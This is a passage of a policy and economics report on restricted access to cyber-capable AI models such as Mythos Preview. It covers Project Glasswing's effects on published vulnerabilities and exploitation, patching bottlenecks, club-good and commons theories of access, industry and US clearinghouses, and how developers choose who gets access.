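Published flaws have risen across the software industry. In a separate count, Epoch AI (2026) tracks flaws rated high or critical from 21 major organizations, including both Glasswing partners and non-partners. Before Mythos Preview was announced, the most these organizations had published in a month was about 490. They published around 1,550 in June 2026 and around 2,500 in July.

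The number of serious flaws published by all organizations that issue CVE numbers has kept climbing. According to Epoch AI's *Cyber vulnerabilities* (2026), it rose from a monthly average of about 1,630 in 2025 to 1,905 in February, 4,125 in June and 8,491 in October. In July, organizations outside the 21 published roughly 2,900 serious flaws, more than all organizations combined published in a typical month of 2025.

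Epoch's count has no comparison group, so it can't show how much of the increase comes from restricted models. Epoch suggests that part of it may come from greater interest in looking for flaws. The count does indicate the workload, because each organization has to work out which flaws apply to it, even though none runs all the affected software. October's total averages more than 270 serious flaws a day.

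### Outside researchers moved to other code

Before Glasswing, large vendors relied heavily on outsiders to find flaws in their software. Many run bug bounty programs, which pay independent researchers for each valid report. None of these researchers received Mythos Preview through Glasswing, and from April those who worked on the partners' code were competing with the model.

Mosk followed 7,237 people and teams who were credited with finding at least one flaw in 2024 and did not work for a partner. He calculated how much of each one's 2024 work was on the partners' code, then counted their credited flaws each month from January 2025 to September 2026. After the launch, someone who had worked only on the partners' code reported 57% fewer flaws in it than someone who had never worked on it, and about two and a half times as many in the code of other non-Chinese vendors. Researchers were as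 likely as before to be active in a given month, so there is no sign that they gave up.

The 57% fall applies to established specialists, whereas the table above counts all outside reports to the partners, which tripled. Most of the additional reports came from newcomers, who had no credits in 2024. The outside total also includes reports from one partner's employees about flaws in another partner's products, and those employees may well have had access to the model.

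Mosk sees the move as a way for the benefits of Mythos Preview to reach users of other software. This spillover (a benefit or harm to others from an access holder's use) would be welcome to outsiders, but it is probably small. Specialists are researchers who found more than half of their 2024 flaws in the partners' code. Before the launch, the 981 specialists each found an average of 0.02 flaws a month in other non-Chinese vendors' code, or about one every four years. At two and a half times that rate, each would find one about every 20 months. Together they would find fewer than 30 additional flaws a month, spread across the products of thousands of companies.

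The specialists' reports of flaws in the partners' code fell somewhat more, by about one flaw per specialist every two years. Mosk's separate estimate still points to a weakly significant increase in their total output. Their reports on the partners' code were already drifting downward during 2025, so the launch may not explain the whole decline.

Credits show which flaws researchers found, but not how long they searched or what they earned. Mosk notes that changes in bounty prices suggest the returns have fallen, but nobody has measured by how much. A researcher who finds as many flaws as before may still earn less if he now reports to vendors that pay smaller bounties or none.

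### Attackers did not exploit more flaws

Publishing a flaw tells attackers about it too. If partners published twice as many, attackers might have exploited twice as many.

Before the launch, attackers exploited 1.4% of the partners' flaws within a month of publication. After the launch, that share fell by 0.9 percentage points, or about two thirds, relative to the trend at Chinese firms. Most of the fall came from flaws that attackers were already using on the day of publication. Relative to the large non-Chinese firms, the fall is statistically significant within three months of publication but not within one.

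The share of published flaws that attackers exploit can fall even if the number they exploit stays the same. Before the launch, the 13 firms together published about 380 flaws a month, and attackers exploited about 6.5 of them, or 1.7%, within three months. If the firms publish 760 and attackers still exploit 6.5, the share drops to 0.9%, but people are no safer from the flaws that attackers exploit. This is roughly what happened. The number of exploited flaws did not change detectably, and Mosk attributes the lower share to dilution.

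The additional flaws looked about as dangerous as earlier ones, according to a widely used scoring system that predicts the chance that attackers will exploit a flaw within 30 days. Researchers and others also published more demonstration exploits, in proportion to the larger number of flaws, at least in the comparison with large non-Chinese firms. But attackers left most of the new flaws alone, perhaps because they have limited capacity and pick only the most profitable targets.

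This result supports the weaker claim for restricted release. The partners published many flaws that attackers were not using, without causing a surge in attacks. The stronger claim is that defenders got to flaws before attackers could use them. If so, the number of flaws already under attack at publication should fall, but so far it hasn't. The partners publish only about four such flaws a month, and attackers probably developed most of the 2026 attacks before the launch, so even a real improvement would be hard to see within six months.

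Mosk calls the decline in the exploited share "suggestive rather than established", and the numbers are very small. In the main study period, attackers exploited 59 of the partners' flaws and eight of the Chinese firms' within three months of publication. The median attack on a Chinese product becomes known 175 days after the flaw is published, compared with the day of publication for the partners, so a count that stops at 30 or 90 days misses most attacks on Chinese products. Mosk can rule out a doubling of attacks on the partners, but not a moderate rise.

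Nearly all the security flaws counted in these calculations became public before or during August 2026, when Z.ai released GLM-5.3 and made a roughly comparable model available to anyone. The results therefore describe how attackers behaved during the head start and are a poor guide to what they do after it ends.

### Is repair the bottleneck?

The published flaws appear to be only a fraction of those found. By May 22, about a month into the program, Anthropic reported that its partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws. Mosk's estimate implies about 470 additional published flaws a month, or 36 for each of 13 firms. The first count is about 20 times the second, but this does not necessarily mean that companies find flaws 20 times faster than they can repair them.

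The two numbers measure different things. Anthropic counted the findings of about 50 partners, not 13, but it counted only serious flaws, while the 470 includes minor ones. The 470 also understates how many flaws the 13 firms published, because it comes from an equation that gives Google no more weight than CrowdStrike. The raw averages imply about 1,100 more a month.

Publication is also delayed because finders, by convention, wait 90 days before disclosing a flaw, or about 45 days after a patch if one comes sooner. Under that convention, a flaw that a partner found in late April could stay secret until mid-June if the partner repaired it within a week, and until late July if the repair took longer. Some repairs are never made public. Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs in its critical systems, 400 of them serious, and a company that repairs its own servers may have no reason to request a CVE number.

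Anthropic didn't publish a confirmation rate for its partners' 10,000 findings, but it did for its own scan of more than 1,000 open-source projects. Outside security firms, and in a few cases Anthropic itself, checked 1,752 flaws that the model had rated high or critical. About 91% were real, but only 62% were both real and as severe as the model had rated them. If the partners' findings had a similar error rate, the true number of serious flaws would be closer to 6,000.

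The evidence on repair differs between companies and volunteers. Mosk measured how quickly vendors fixed flaws reported to them by the Zero Day Initiative, a program that passes researchers' findings to vendors. He found no slowdown among the partners and can rule out one of more than about 13%. The maintainers of several versions of Linux also passed on fixes for flaws in the partners' software as promptly as before, typically within a day. But the Zero Day Initiative normally publishes a flaw only after the vendor has fixed it, so the data leave out flaws still awaiting repair. If repair had become a bottleneck, this measure might well miss it.

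Open-source projects, which often depend on volunteers, show clearer strain. By May 22, Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to their maintainers, who had patched 75, though much of the 90-day period was still to run. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to report more slowly because they needed time to write patches. Companies that used Anthropic's scanning product, with a model on general sale, patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks, but they were fixing their own code and didn't need to persuade a volunteer first.

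Repair was therefore a constraint for open-source software in May. Nobody outside the companies can tell whether the same was true for the large vendors, because neither Anthropic nor its partners have published a list of each partner's confirmed findings with the dates of discovery and repair.

The number of findings has kept growing. Unit 42, the research arm of Glasswing partner Palo Alto Networks, reports 14,090 new flaws in 3,915 open-source projects. But in Mosk's data, Palo Alto Networks has about 14 flaws a month over the summer, because he assigns each flaw to the company whose product contains it, not the one that found it.

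In November, the EU cybersecurity agency ENISA and CERT-EU, the security team for the EU's own institutions, described using several frontier models, some of them through OpenAI's Daybreak program, to examine 27 software projects. According to OpenAI, the projects' maintainers assessed 88 possible flaws and confirmed 95%, or about 84.

That impressive rate suggests that expert users can avoid flooding maintainers with false alarms. But a company that sells one of the tools relayed the figure, which covers only the findings that maintainers had assessed. Without a comparison group, it can't show whether restricted models did better than public ones would have.

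ENISA's earlier work with OpenAI's models provides an example of such a finding. Clubic's *L'ENISA, l'agence de cybersécurité européenne, s'appuie sur OpenAI pour combler ses vulnérabilités* describes a flaw in Vulnerability-Lookup, an open-source program for tracking vulnerabilities. The program didn't check whether somebody had already used an account recovery link, so an attacker could use it again to reset the password and take over the account. The flaw would not have shown up as a crash. The developers have since fixed it. ENISA got access to the models only after months of requests.

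### Exposed parties that no study has measured

All these measurements cover only vendors and the Linux distributions that pass on their fixes. The exposure window described earlier closes only when the customer installs the patch, and Mosk states that he does not observe this step. His study shows that Microsoft now publishes far more flaws, but whether the hospital running an old version of Windows is safer depends on whether it keeps up with the patches.

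There is reason to doubt that many organizations apply patches quickly. In an ENISA survey, 45% of the companies that manage IT systems for others took more than three months to apply critical patches to critical systems, according to Help Net Security's *EU cyber scores look healthy, but 45% of surveyed IT providers take* (2026). Each slow company leaves all its customers exposed. The survey doesn't compare periods before and after Glasswing, so it can't show whether the extra patches have made the delays longer.

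No one has measured harm to the organizations that depend on this software either. Infobae's *Los electrodomésticos inteligentes, bajo amenaza* (2026) reports that in October and November 2026, attacks on supermarket refrigeration systems affected at least nine European countries, and other attacks hit blood banks in France and elsewhere. Mosk's records would show at most that attackers had exploited a particular flaw. They don't record how many supermarkets lost their stock or which patients waited for blood. No study has tested whether wider or narrower access to AI would have made such attacks less likely.

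Mosk names and studies only 13 of Glasswing's roughly 200 members, so most are missing from the results. The later members, in power, water and healthcare, resemble ordinary exposed parties much more than Google does. Users in excluded countries are also missing. The Chinese firms he studies make software and equipment, but a Chinese hospital that runs Windows may have gained from Glasswing even though Huawei could not join.

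Effects are hardest to measure for custom software, such as a hospital's home-built appointment system. No vendor publishes its flaws, no bounty program pays people to find them, and no catalog is likely to record when attackers exploit one. Even a larger or longer version of Mosk's study would not cover it.

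## Whether restricted AI is a club good or a commons

Economists classify goods by whether anyone can exclude others from using them and whether one person's use leaves less for everybody else. Arguments over who should get a restricted model often depend on which kind of good people think it is. People who see it as a club good ask how many members the club can hold, while those who see it as a commons ask who should write the rules.

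A sandwich is a private good, because a shop can refuse to sell it and only one person can eat it. Street lighting is a public good, because a town can't easily light the road for only some walkers, and one person's use leaves just as much light for others. A swimming pool with a locked gate is a club good, because the owner can keep people out but members can share the pool until it gets crowded. A fishery is a common-pool resource, because it is hard to fence off and every catch leaves fewer fish.

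A program such as Glasswing involves all four kinds, and it also creates a harm that people can't avoid.

| Part of the program | Can anyone exclude others? | Does one person's use leave less for others? | Kind of good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permission to use the model | Yes | Hardly, until the service is crowded | Club good |
| Compute (the chips that run the model) | Yes | Yes | Private good |
| Unpublished findings | Yes, while they stay secret | No, but each extra reader might leak them | Club good |
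| Patches released to everyone | No | No | Public good |
| Time of the people who maintain open-source code | Hardly, since anyone can send a report | Yes | Common-pool resource |
| Risk of misuse | No, nobody can opt out | Hardly | Public harm |

Approving one more user takes nothing from the others, but running the model for that user leaves them less compute, because a chip processing a bank's code can't process a hospital's at the same time. The developer can admit more people by buying chips if compute is what limits the program, but not if the limit is the model's danger.

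Crowding among people who share unpublished findings is unusual because it comes from the risk of leaks. Ten companies that distribute Linux can all use the same report of a flaw without using it up, but each person who reads the report might leak it. The group is too crowded once it can no longer keep the report secret.

A patch becomes a public good only when somebody releases it to everyone, and it is a club good if the vendor reserves it for paying customers.

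The risk of misuse is close to a public bad, the harmful counterpart of a public good, because one hospital's exposure doesn't reduce another's. The fit is not exact, because attackers have limited time and a gang that finds one hospital well defended may attack another instead.

Mythos Preview produced a club good, a public good and a public harm. Mozilla could use the model while most of the world couldn't. Mozilla's fixes then went to everyone who updated Firefox. Intruders also got into Mythos through one of Anthropic's vendors, which endangered people who had no say in how Anthropic managed its vendors.

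### How many members a club should have

The economist James Buchanan set out the theory of such goods in *An Economic Theory of Clubs* (1965). He assumed that members are alike and share the cost equally. Suppose a pool costs $10,000 a year and has ten members. An eleventh would cut each person's share from $1,000 to about $909, so the first ten should admit her if the extra crowding bothers each of them by less than $91. By the time there are 50 members, one more saves each of them only about $4. The club has reached its best size when, for each member:

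**saving from one more member = crowding from one more member**

Buchanan also let members choose the size of the pool, so the full solution has a second condition, that enlarging the pool slightly would cost as much as the enlargement is worth to the people sharing it. For AI, this means a program with more compute can have more members before it becomes crowded.

Yew-Kwang Ng objected in 1973 that Buchanan had found the best club size for the average member. Ng argued that a society should care about the total benefit, including what the people turned away would have gained. For AI, the total also has to include the effects on outsiders who will never apply for access but whose safety depends on what members do.

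Suppose, as an invented example, that organizations join in order of how much they gain, and the nth one gains 100/n, in any unit of money. The tenth gains 10 and the fiftieth gains 2. Each new member costs the others a total of 2 through crowding, such as slower service. A newcomer can compensate the others as long as it gains at least 2, so membership stops at 50.

Now suppose that the nth member's repairs are worth 300/n to outsiders. Suppose also that each member adds a one-in-a-thousand chance of a leak, and a leak would do 5,000 of harm. The expected harm is then 5 per member. Counting everybody, the nth member is worth admitting if:

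**100/n + 300/n ≥ 2 + 5**

This holds up to the 57th member, so a club of 50 is slightly too small. If the spillover is only 100/n, the left side shrinks to 200/n and the two sides are equal at n = 28.6, so the 28th member is the last one worth admitting. A club of 50 is then much too large, although its members' own gains and costs haven't changed.

| Spillover from the nth member | Expected leak harm per member | Size the members choose | Best size for everyone |
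|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 300/n | 5 | 50 | 57 |
| 100/n | 5 | 50 | About 29 |
| 300/n | 0 | 50 | 200 |
| 100/n | 0 | 50 | 100 |

Admitting too many members does more harm here than admitting too few. Stopping at 50 members instead of 57 loses about 3 units of total benefit out of roughly 1,450, because the seven missing members would add little. Having 50 members instead of 28 loses about 40 units out of 590.

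In general, members choose the right size only if the last one they admit does outsiders exactly as much good as harm. With a leak harm of 5, the fiftieth member would have to bring outsiders a benefit of 5. Whether a program is too small depends on what the next applicant would repair for others and how likely it is to leak, not on whether the program has 50 or 200 members.

The last two rows of the table describe what happens once anyone can download a comparable model. A leak then does almost no additional harm, and the club is too small under either assumption. According to Anthropic, anyone could download a model comparable to Mythos Preview by late September. But developers keep adding stronger models to their programs, and leaking one of those would still do harm. The example therefore supports releasing older restricted models more strongly than letting many more people use the newest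 one.

Real members aren't interchangeable, which is a serious problem for the theory. JPMorganChase may gain a great deal from searching its own systems, but it published no flaws that others could fix. A volunteer who maintains a free software library may gain nothing from access but use it to protect millions of users. A club that admitted whoever gained most would take the bank first. Anthropic at least considered outsiders when it looked for partners whose failure could affect more than 100 million people.

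Anthropic, not the members, runs Glasswing and decides how many members it has. It charges the same price for the restricted Mythos 5.2 as for the public version, so an excluded organization can't get in by paying more to cover the costs it imposes on others. Buchanan's theory predicts what the partners would want, but not what a developer with its own revenue, reputation and rivals will do.

The Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) objects to the club itself. It argues that restricting access concentrates control over AI in a few companies and US agencies, and diverts money and attention from repairing weak systems. It adds that exclusion works only until open models catch up, which it expected to take six to nine months. It accepts that a temporary restriction may have been right for Mythos. The calculation can account for open models catching up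 by setting the leak harm to zero, but it can't account for the concentration of power, because that harm comes from who controls access and would remain however many members the club had.

### Clubs that share fixes

Several companies have formed clubs around patches as well as models. Chainguard, a software security firm, launched one called Athena on June 15, 2026. Members submit flaws they have found, often with Mythos or OpenAI's restricted models, and choose who can see them and how long they stay secret. Chainguard removes duplicates, prepares repaired versions of the software and gives them to members before the flaws become public.

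IBM and its subsidiary Red Hat announced Lightwell in May and committed $5 billion to it. Many large organizations run old or customized versions of open-source software and can't easily move to the latest one. Lightwell offers them subscriptions to fixes adapted to the versions they already run. Red Hat also offers a "selective, higher-touch" tier in which eligible customers can request particular fixes. At first only financial firms could join that tier, with healthcare to follow later.

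Saini's *Security and Vendor response*, an analysis for the industry body OpenUK, gives arguments for and against these arrangements. A patch that only members receive is harder for attackers to study. But paying members get fixes first for software that everyone relies on and that volunteers often wrote for free. Red Hat has promised to submit its fixes to the original projects. Saini thinks it is too early to tell whether such promises are enough.

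According to Help Net Security's *The Chainguard Athena coalition already shipped 2,000 patches*, Chainguard's chief executive, Dan Lorenc, said at the launch that the first coordinated disclosures were about a month away. If members could install some of the 2,000 patches immediately, they had those patches about a month before outsiders did.

That doesn't necessarily leave outsiders worse off. If nobody would have found the flaw without Athena, an outsider who gets the fix a month after members still gets a fix it would otherwise have lacked. But if the volunteers could have released the fix in a week, the outsider has waited three weeks longer because of the club. As Saini points out, no vendor publishes how long a fix takes to get from its members to the public project, or what share of findings ever gets there.

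These clubs also have many members in common. JPMorganChase is in Glasswing, Athena, Lightwell and a fourth scheme called Akrites. No hospital appears in Saini's lists of members for Athena and Lightwell or in Akrites' list of founders.

### What a commons would need

Garrett Hardin's essay *The Tragedy of the Commons* (1968) argues that people overuse shared resources. Each herder on a shared pasture gains the full value of an extra cow but bears only part of the damage, so all of them add cows until the grass is gone. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), the political scientist Elinor Ostrom answered with cases in which this hadn't happened. In the Swiss village of Törbel, for centuries no one could send more cows to the shared summer pasture than they could feed through the winter. The villagers wrote and enforced this rule themselves.

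Ostrom used such cases to identify eight principles that long-lived commons tend to follow. The examples on the right show one way to apply them to software flaws.

| Ostrom's principle | Example for shared findings |
|---|---|
| Clear boundaries | A list of who may see unpublished flaws, and in which software |
| Rules that fit local conditions | Longer secrecy for hospital equipment than for a browser that updates itself |
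| People affected by the rules can help change them | Votes for maintainers and hospitals as well as technology companies |
| Monitors who answer to the members | A record of who opened each report and when they fixed the flaw |
| Penalties that increase with the offense | A warning for one late repair, suspension for several |
| Quick, cheap ways to settle disputes | A referee who decides whether two reports describe the same flaw |
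| Governments accept the group's right to organize | Legal protection for companies that share findings in good faith |
| Layers of organization for large systems | Project teams for most flaws, a national body for those that affect many sectors |

Using knowledge doesn't deplete it, so the theory needed adjusting for information. Charlotte Hess and Ostrom did this in *Understanding Knowledge as a Commons* (2007). They worried less about overuse than about companies restricting access to knowledge, or people using it without contributing any. Saini's complaint about paid patches is a concern of this kind.

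Members of an AI security commons could share three resources: findings, the capacity to scan code, and patches. Only scanning capacity resembles Törbel's pasture, because two scans can't use the same chip at once. Patches fit the model of a knowledge commons well. Findings fit neither model well, because the group has to share them freely among defenders while keeping them from everyone else until a fix is ready.

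Rules are also harder to enforce than in a village, where neighbors can count each other's cows, because members can't see whether somebody has copied an exploit. Suspending a member may discourage late repairs, but expelling one after a leak won't make the leaked flaw secret again. Aspen Digital published a proposal for participants' obligations to one another, including secure handling and prompt sharing of lessons, with penalties for misuse set in advance. Its four authors work at Comcast, a communications company that would benefit if such rules gave more infrastructure operators access.

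Ostrom cautioned that her cases were fairly small, affecting between 50 and 15,000 people, and that those people depended heavily on the resource. A popular software library has millions of users, most of whom don't know they use it. The most important members, the AI companies, can also leave and take their models with them, whereas a Törbel farmer couldn't take the pasture.

### Shared scanning of open-source code

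Open-source maintainers' time fits Hardin's account best. Anyone with a capable model can scan a free library and send its maintainers a report. If five companies report the same flaw and each report takes two hours to check, the maintainers spend ten hours and waste eight of them, while each company sees only its own useful report. Saini notes that GitHub, which hosts much of the world's open-source code, was making over 6,000 decisions a month about security notices this spring and still received more than it could review.

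Akrites tries to manage this problem. The Linux Foundation (2026) announced it on June 25 with 19 founding members, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and the banks Citi and JPMorganChase. The members share a team that collects findings, removes duplicates and works with each project's maintainers on one confidential fix.

It follows some of Ostrom's principles. Organizations join by contributing engineers or money, which sets a boundary around the group and ties membership to contribution. Fixes go back to each project "on maintainers' terms", so the people who look after the code keep control of it.

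Some developers doubted this. One wrote on a public mailing list that they had heard Akrites would declare itself the maintainer of any project that didn't fix its software fast enough. David Wheeler (2026), who works at the Linux Foundation but not on Akrites, replied that Akrites would step in only where a critical package had no active maintainer. His reading matches the announcement, but the complaint shows why Ostrom wanted the people affected by rules to help write them. Among the founders, only the Rust Foundation exists to support a particular open-source project. The announcement doesn't explain how other maintainers could change Akrites' policies, and it lists no penalties for members who leak findings or keep sending their own reports.

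The Linux Foundation will measure Akrites's success "in patch deployment, not publication", according to SecurityWeek. This demanding standard would count whether the hospital has installed the fix, which no study has yet measured. But installation is still far from being the main problem. Endor Labs, a founding member that sells security software, said at the launch that fewer than 5% of the thousands of confirmed open-source flaws found in recent months had a patch.

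### The US clearinghouse

President Trump ordered the Treasury to set up a government counterpart on June 2. It is meant to coordinate scans, confirm flaws and set priorities for repair "in voluntary collaboration" with AI companies and infrastructure operators (*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, Federal Register, 2026). The White House launched it in July as Gold Eagle (White House, 2026).

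The clearinghouse's stated aim fits a commons. A senior official told reporters that the government wanted to avoid wasting resources on scanning for and fixing the same vulnerabilities, according to Hadas Gold's *White House launches AI cybersecurity clearinghouse* (CNN, 2026). The White House wouldn't name the companies taking part. Consumer Finance Monitor's *White House Launches Gold Eagle AI Cybersecurity Clearinghouse* (2026) noted that outsiders didn't yet know how a company could join or what rules would cover the information it shared.

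By August the government had explained somewhat more about Gold Eagle. ExecutiveGov's *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting* describes software that screens incoming reports and removes duplicates. Reports that qualify become cases in VINCE, an existing system that the US cybersecurity agency CISA uses to coordinate repairs with vendors. CISA presents Gold Eagle as a supplement to private efforts.

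By Ostrom's principles, Gold Eagle is more a government service than a commons. Federal agencies write the rules, and participation is voluntary. SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026) reports that Gold Eagle coordinates repairs without ordering companies to make them. A vendor that ignores a serious flaw therefore faces no penalty from the clearinghouse. Companies that take part still have to work out questions of liability and confidentiality, according to Mondaq's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing*.

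In Cybersecurity Dive's *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (2026), Katie Moussouris, who runs the consultancy Luta Security, argued that a clearinghouse can restrain only the people who agree to coordinate, and that researchers around the world will go on scanning whatever they like. She thought a more realistic goal was to stop government agencies from duplicating one another's scans. She also warned that CERT/CC, the university-based group that handles the reports, lacked the analysts for a program of this size. Without more money, reports could wait weeks or months.

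Keeping unrepaired flaws in one central database creates a risk that attackers will get all of them at once. Suppose a thousand projects each store their own reports, and each has a 1% chance of a break-in this year. On average, attackers would get the flaws of ten projects. If all thousand share one database with the same 1% chance, the average is still ten, but a single break-in exposes every project. Moussouris expects the chance of a break-in to rise too, because a database holding so many flaws is worth far more effort to attack. The government would have to protect it much better than the typical project protects its own reports just to keep the average loss from rising.

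She still thought a well-run clearinghouse could help. Experts in the same article were most positive about the clearinghouse telling people which patches matter, because the government knows which industries foreign hackers and criminal gangs are targeting. It could also advise people who run equipment they can't patch. If the government published this advice, it would be a public good, and hospitals that belong to no club could use it.

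Alex Stamos, the security chief at the AI coding security firm Corridor, saw no need for the government to step in. Infosecurity Magazine counted at least five major projects for AI-found flaws in open-source software, all announced within two months. Ostrom's last principle allows for several bodies if each has its own level of work, but these projects overlap. Lorenc expects that every flaw will eventually need "some flowchart about who you tell in what order", but nobody has agreed on one. CISA did set a rule for its own cases. CERT/CC told users that after November 17 all reports to the agency had to go through a new version of VINCE, though this doesn't apply to people who report directly to a vendor.

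### Whether to help the strongest or the weakest

Neither Buchanan nor Ostrom explains which defender should get help first. The economist Jack Hirshleifer offered a way to decide in *From Weakest-Link to Best-Shot* (1983). He imagined an island where each citizen builds the part of the sea wall along his own land. The sea comes in over the lowest part, so everyone's safety depends on whoever built least. He contrasted this weakest-link good with missile defense, a best-shot good in which several batteries fire at one incoming missile and only the most accurate has to hit.

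Suppose three organizations have security levels of 9, 6 and 2, and there are two units of help to give away:

| Who gets the help | New levels | If the strongest determines safety | If the weakest determines safety |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| The strongest | 11, 6, 2 | 11 | 2 |
| The weakest | 9, 6, 4 | 9 | 4 |

Finding a flaw in shared code is close to a best-shot good. Only one team had to find the 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, and a second discovery would have added no protection. This is a reason to give the newest model to the most skilled searchers, provided that they release the fix. Hirshleifer also showed that people are tempted to wait for someone else to provide best-shot goods. For example, thousands of companies may use the same free library, and each can hope that Google will scan it.

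The security of connected systems can be a weakest-link good. If an IT provider has a trusted connection to 50 clients, an attacker who gets in through the most careless one may reach the others. Extra protection for the best-defended client doesn't reduce that risk. The 2017 worm fit this description less well, because a patched machine was safe even if the one beside it wasn't. If attackers break into a hospital's homemade appointment system and can go no further, only that hospital and its patients suffer. Helping the hospital may still be right, even though it doesn't protect everyone.

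Ee and Kraprayoon (2026), in *Beyond Glasswing*, make a similar choice without using Hirshleifer's terms. They would help some defenders, such as cloud companies, because their improvements protect many customers, and others, such as water and power suppliers, because of the consequences if they fail. They warn that poorly defended organizations have survived partly because skilled attackers were scarce, and that AI is removing this protection by making attacks cheaper.

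Giving a weak defender access to a model may not improve its security at all. IAPS's *Advancing America's Cyber Strategy with Differential Access* observes that many infrastructure operators lack the expertise, money or trust to use AI for defense. Trump's order asks CISA to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including frontier models where appropriate. An engineer who installs patches would probably help a hospital with two IT staff more than access to Mythos would. Ee and Kraprayoon suggest sending engineers to work inside such organizations.

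Another reason not to start with the model is that keeping it secure is itself a weakest-link good, because intruders need only one careless access holder. Poor security makes a hospital most in need of protection, but also one of the riskiest places to put a restricted model. A security firm or cloud provider can use the model on the hospital's behalf and deliver the repairs, which protects the hospital without giving intruders another way to reach the model.

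## Who decides which organizations and countries get access

Someone has to turn aims such as helping the most skilled searchers or protecting the weakest hospitals into a list of who gets access. In Project Glasswing, Anthropic made the list itself. OpenAI let people apply and checked who they were. The US government also began helping to choose in June 2026, and how much of the decision it took over is still disputed.

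### When the developer picks the partners

Anthropic first looked for organizations whose code is widely used. It describes these partners as responsible for infrastructure that billions of people depend on. Capacity's *Anthropic takes Project Glasswing to critical infrastructure operators in 15 countries* (2026) reports that each organization also had to meet security requirements before it got the model.

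Organizations that Anthropic passed over had usually never applied, so they had no refusal to contest, and nobody outside the company had the authority to correct an omission. ERP Today's *Anthropic Expands Project Glasswing into Critical Infrastructure* points out that Anthropic identified neither the 150 or so organizations it added in June nor their countries. This made it hard for an excluded organization to argue that it deserved a place more than an existing partner did.

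This method tends to miss organizations that run other people's software. Catenaa (2026) notes that power, water, healthcare and communications were absent from the first group, although failures in those sectors can kill people. Anthropic added those sectors in June. The method can also miss companies Anthropic has never heard of, such as a small firm whose code is used in thousands of other products. Open-source maintainers, however, could apply for access.

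At the launch, Anthropic justified limiting access to a small group by arguing that these capabilities would soon spread, possibly to people with no commitment to using them safely, and that this could severely harm public safety and national security. If time is that short, hand-picking 50 organizations has a practical advantage because they can start immediately.

### When applicants prove who they are

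In OpenAI's original program, individuals verified their identity through a page on ChatGPT, and companies asked their OpenAI representative for access. People who wanted the more permissive models went through deeper checks, according to TechRound. OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber* prohibited even verified users from stealing data, creating or deploying malware, or testing systems without authorization.

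OpenAI preferred this method because it wanted automated checks and evidence of trustworthiness to replace manual decisions. It also objected to deciding centrally who gets to defend themselves. In its cybersecurity action plan, OpenAI rejects both unrestricted release and access for only a few selected organizations, according to TechInformed's *OpenAI expands cyber AI access for vetted defenders*. Help Net Security's *Time to keep up with AI-driven attacks is narrowing, OpenAI says* reports that attackers already use AI for phishing, reconnaissance and malware, so OpenAI wants to equip trusted defenders faster than attackers can adapt.

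The objection to central decisions applies to OpenAI too, though less strongly. In its action plan, OpenAI promises to democratize defensive tools for "trusted actors", but it decides who counts as trusted. It writes the tests, sets the tiers and rejects applicants, and no outside body can overrule a rejection. But anyone who thinks they qualify can apply, which matters a lot to small firms that Anthropic never noticed.

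Verification excludes people who can't or won't prove who they are. Many security researchers publish under pseudonyms, and some live under governments that would punish them for their work. A volunteer maintainer has no OpenAI representative to call. For smaller organizations, the plan relies on intermediaries such as security service providers, industry bodies and programs that CISA supports. The hospital with two IT staff could get help this way without being verified itself, but only if an intermediary takes it on.

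The two companies' disagreement depends partly on how well a check can tell defenders from attackers. As an invented example, suppose 10,000 people apply, of whom 100 are attackers and the rest are defenders. A loose check stops 90 attackers and wrongly refuses 495 defenders. A strict one stops 99 attackers but refuses 1,980 defenders.

| Check | Attackers admitted | Defenders refused |
|---|---:|---:|
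| Loose | 10 | 495 |
| Strict | 1 | 1,980 |

The strict check keeps out nine more attackers and refuses 1,485 more defenders, or 165 defenders for each attacker. It is worth using only if one attacker with the model would do more harm than those 165 defenders would prevent. That may well be true of a new model with no available equivalent, but it is much less likely once attackers can download a comparable one. Without real error rates, outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI's checks are too loose or too strict.

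Identity is also easier to check than intention. Someone with a verified identity and job can still lie about why they want the model, and a thief can use an honest person's account, so OpenAI also has to monitor how people use the model.

### The differential access framework

The year before Mythos Preview, *Asymmetry by Design* (Ee et al., 2025), a paper from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, proposed a procedure for making these choices. It calls the procedure differential access, which means shaping access to AI's cyber capabilities so that defenders gain an advantage over attackers.

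The developer first measures what the model can do. Ee and colleagues suggest using AISI's scale, which runs from 0, for no cybersecurity skill, to 6, for the skill of a well-resourced state. The developer should go by the highest score, treating a model that scores 2 in one area and 5 in another as a 5. Next, the developer decides what it wants to achieve, such as fewer flaws in widely used open-source libraries. It then assesses how much depends on each possible user and how well that user could use the model and keep it secure. It uses all of this to choose one of three approaches or a blend of them.

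| Approach | Suitable capabilities | Who gets access | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promote access | Lower risk, such as those that open-weight models already have | Everyone, with extra help for important defenders | Little oversight of misuse |
| Manage access | Medium risk | Verified users, with more capability at higher tiers | Complicated to run, and can be slow |
| Deny by default | Highest risk, such as giving a criminal gang the abilities of a state | A few defenders, with strict vetting and monitoring | Most defenders go without |

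Defenders have priority in all three approaches. Even under deny by default, Ee and colleagues want developers to look for ways to help defenders, though they accept that in the most extreme case only the developer and governments might have access.

Ee and colleagues argue against simply locking a dangerous model away, because other developers and governments will go on building similar models, and someone may steal one or use it in an attack. Defenders who have never worked with such a model would then be unprepared, a situation Ee and colleagues call an "offensive overhang". The longer defenders go without access to one, the more flaws remain for the first attacker to find.

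Glasswing in April was close to deny by default. OpenAI's tiers and those Anthropic introduced in October are closer to managed access. By the framework's logic, this shift was in the right direction because open-weight models had caught up with Mythos Preview in the meantime.

Under Ee and colleagues' framework, users generally have to meet higher requirements as models become more capable, so the hospital loses its claim to access just as the danger to it grows. Ee and colleagues warn that strict schemes can widen the gap between rich and poor organizations. In one of their schemes, the owner of a powerful model, perhaps a government, keeps the model and runs simulated attacks on other organizations' systems as a service. The hospital would get a list of its security weaknesses without using the model itself.

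The framework doesn't settle how to rank a water company against a payments network, because there is no common unit for measuring how much depends on each. It also treats selection mainly as the developer's job, an assumption that was no longer safe by the summer of 2026.

### How the US government began to choose

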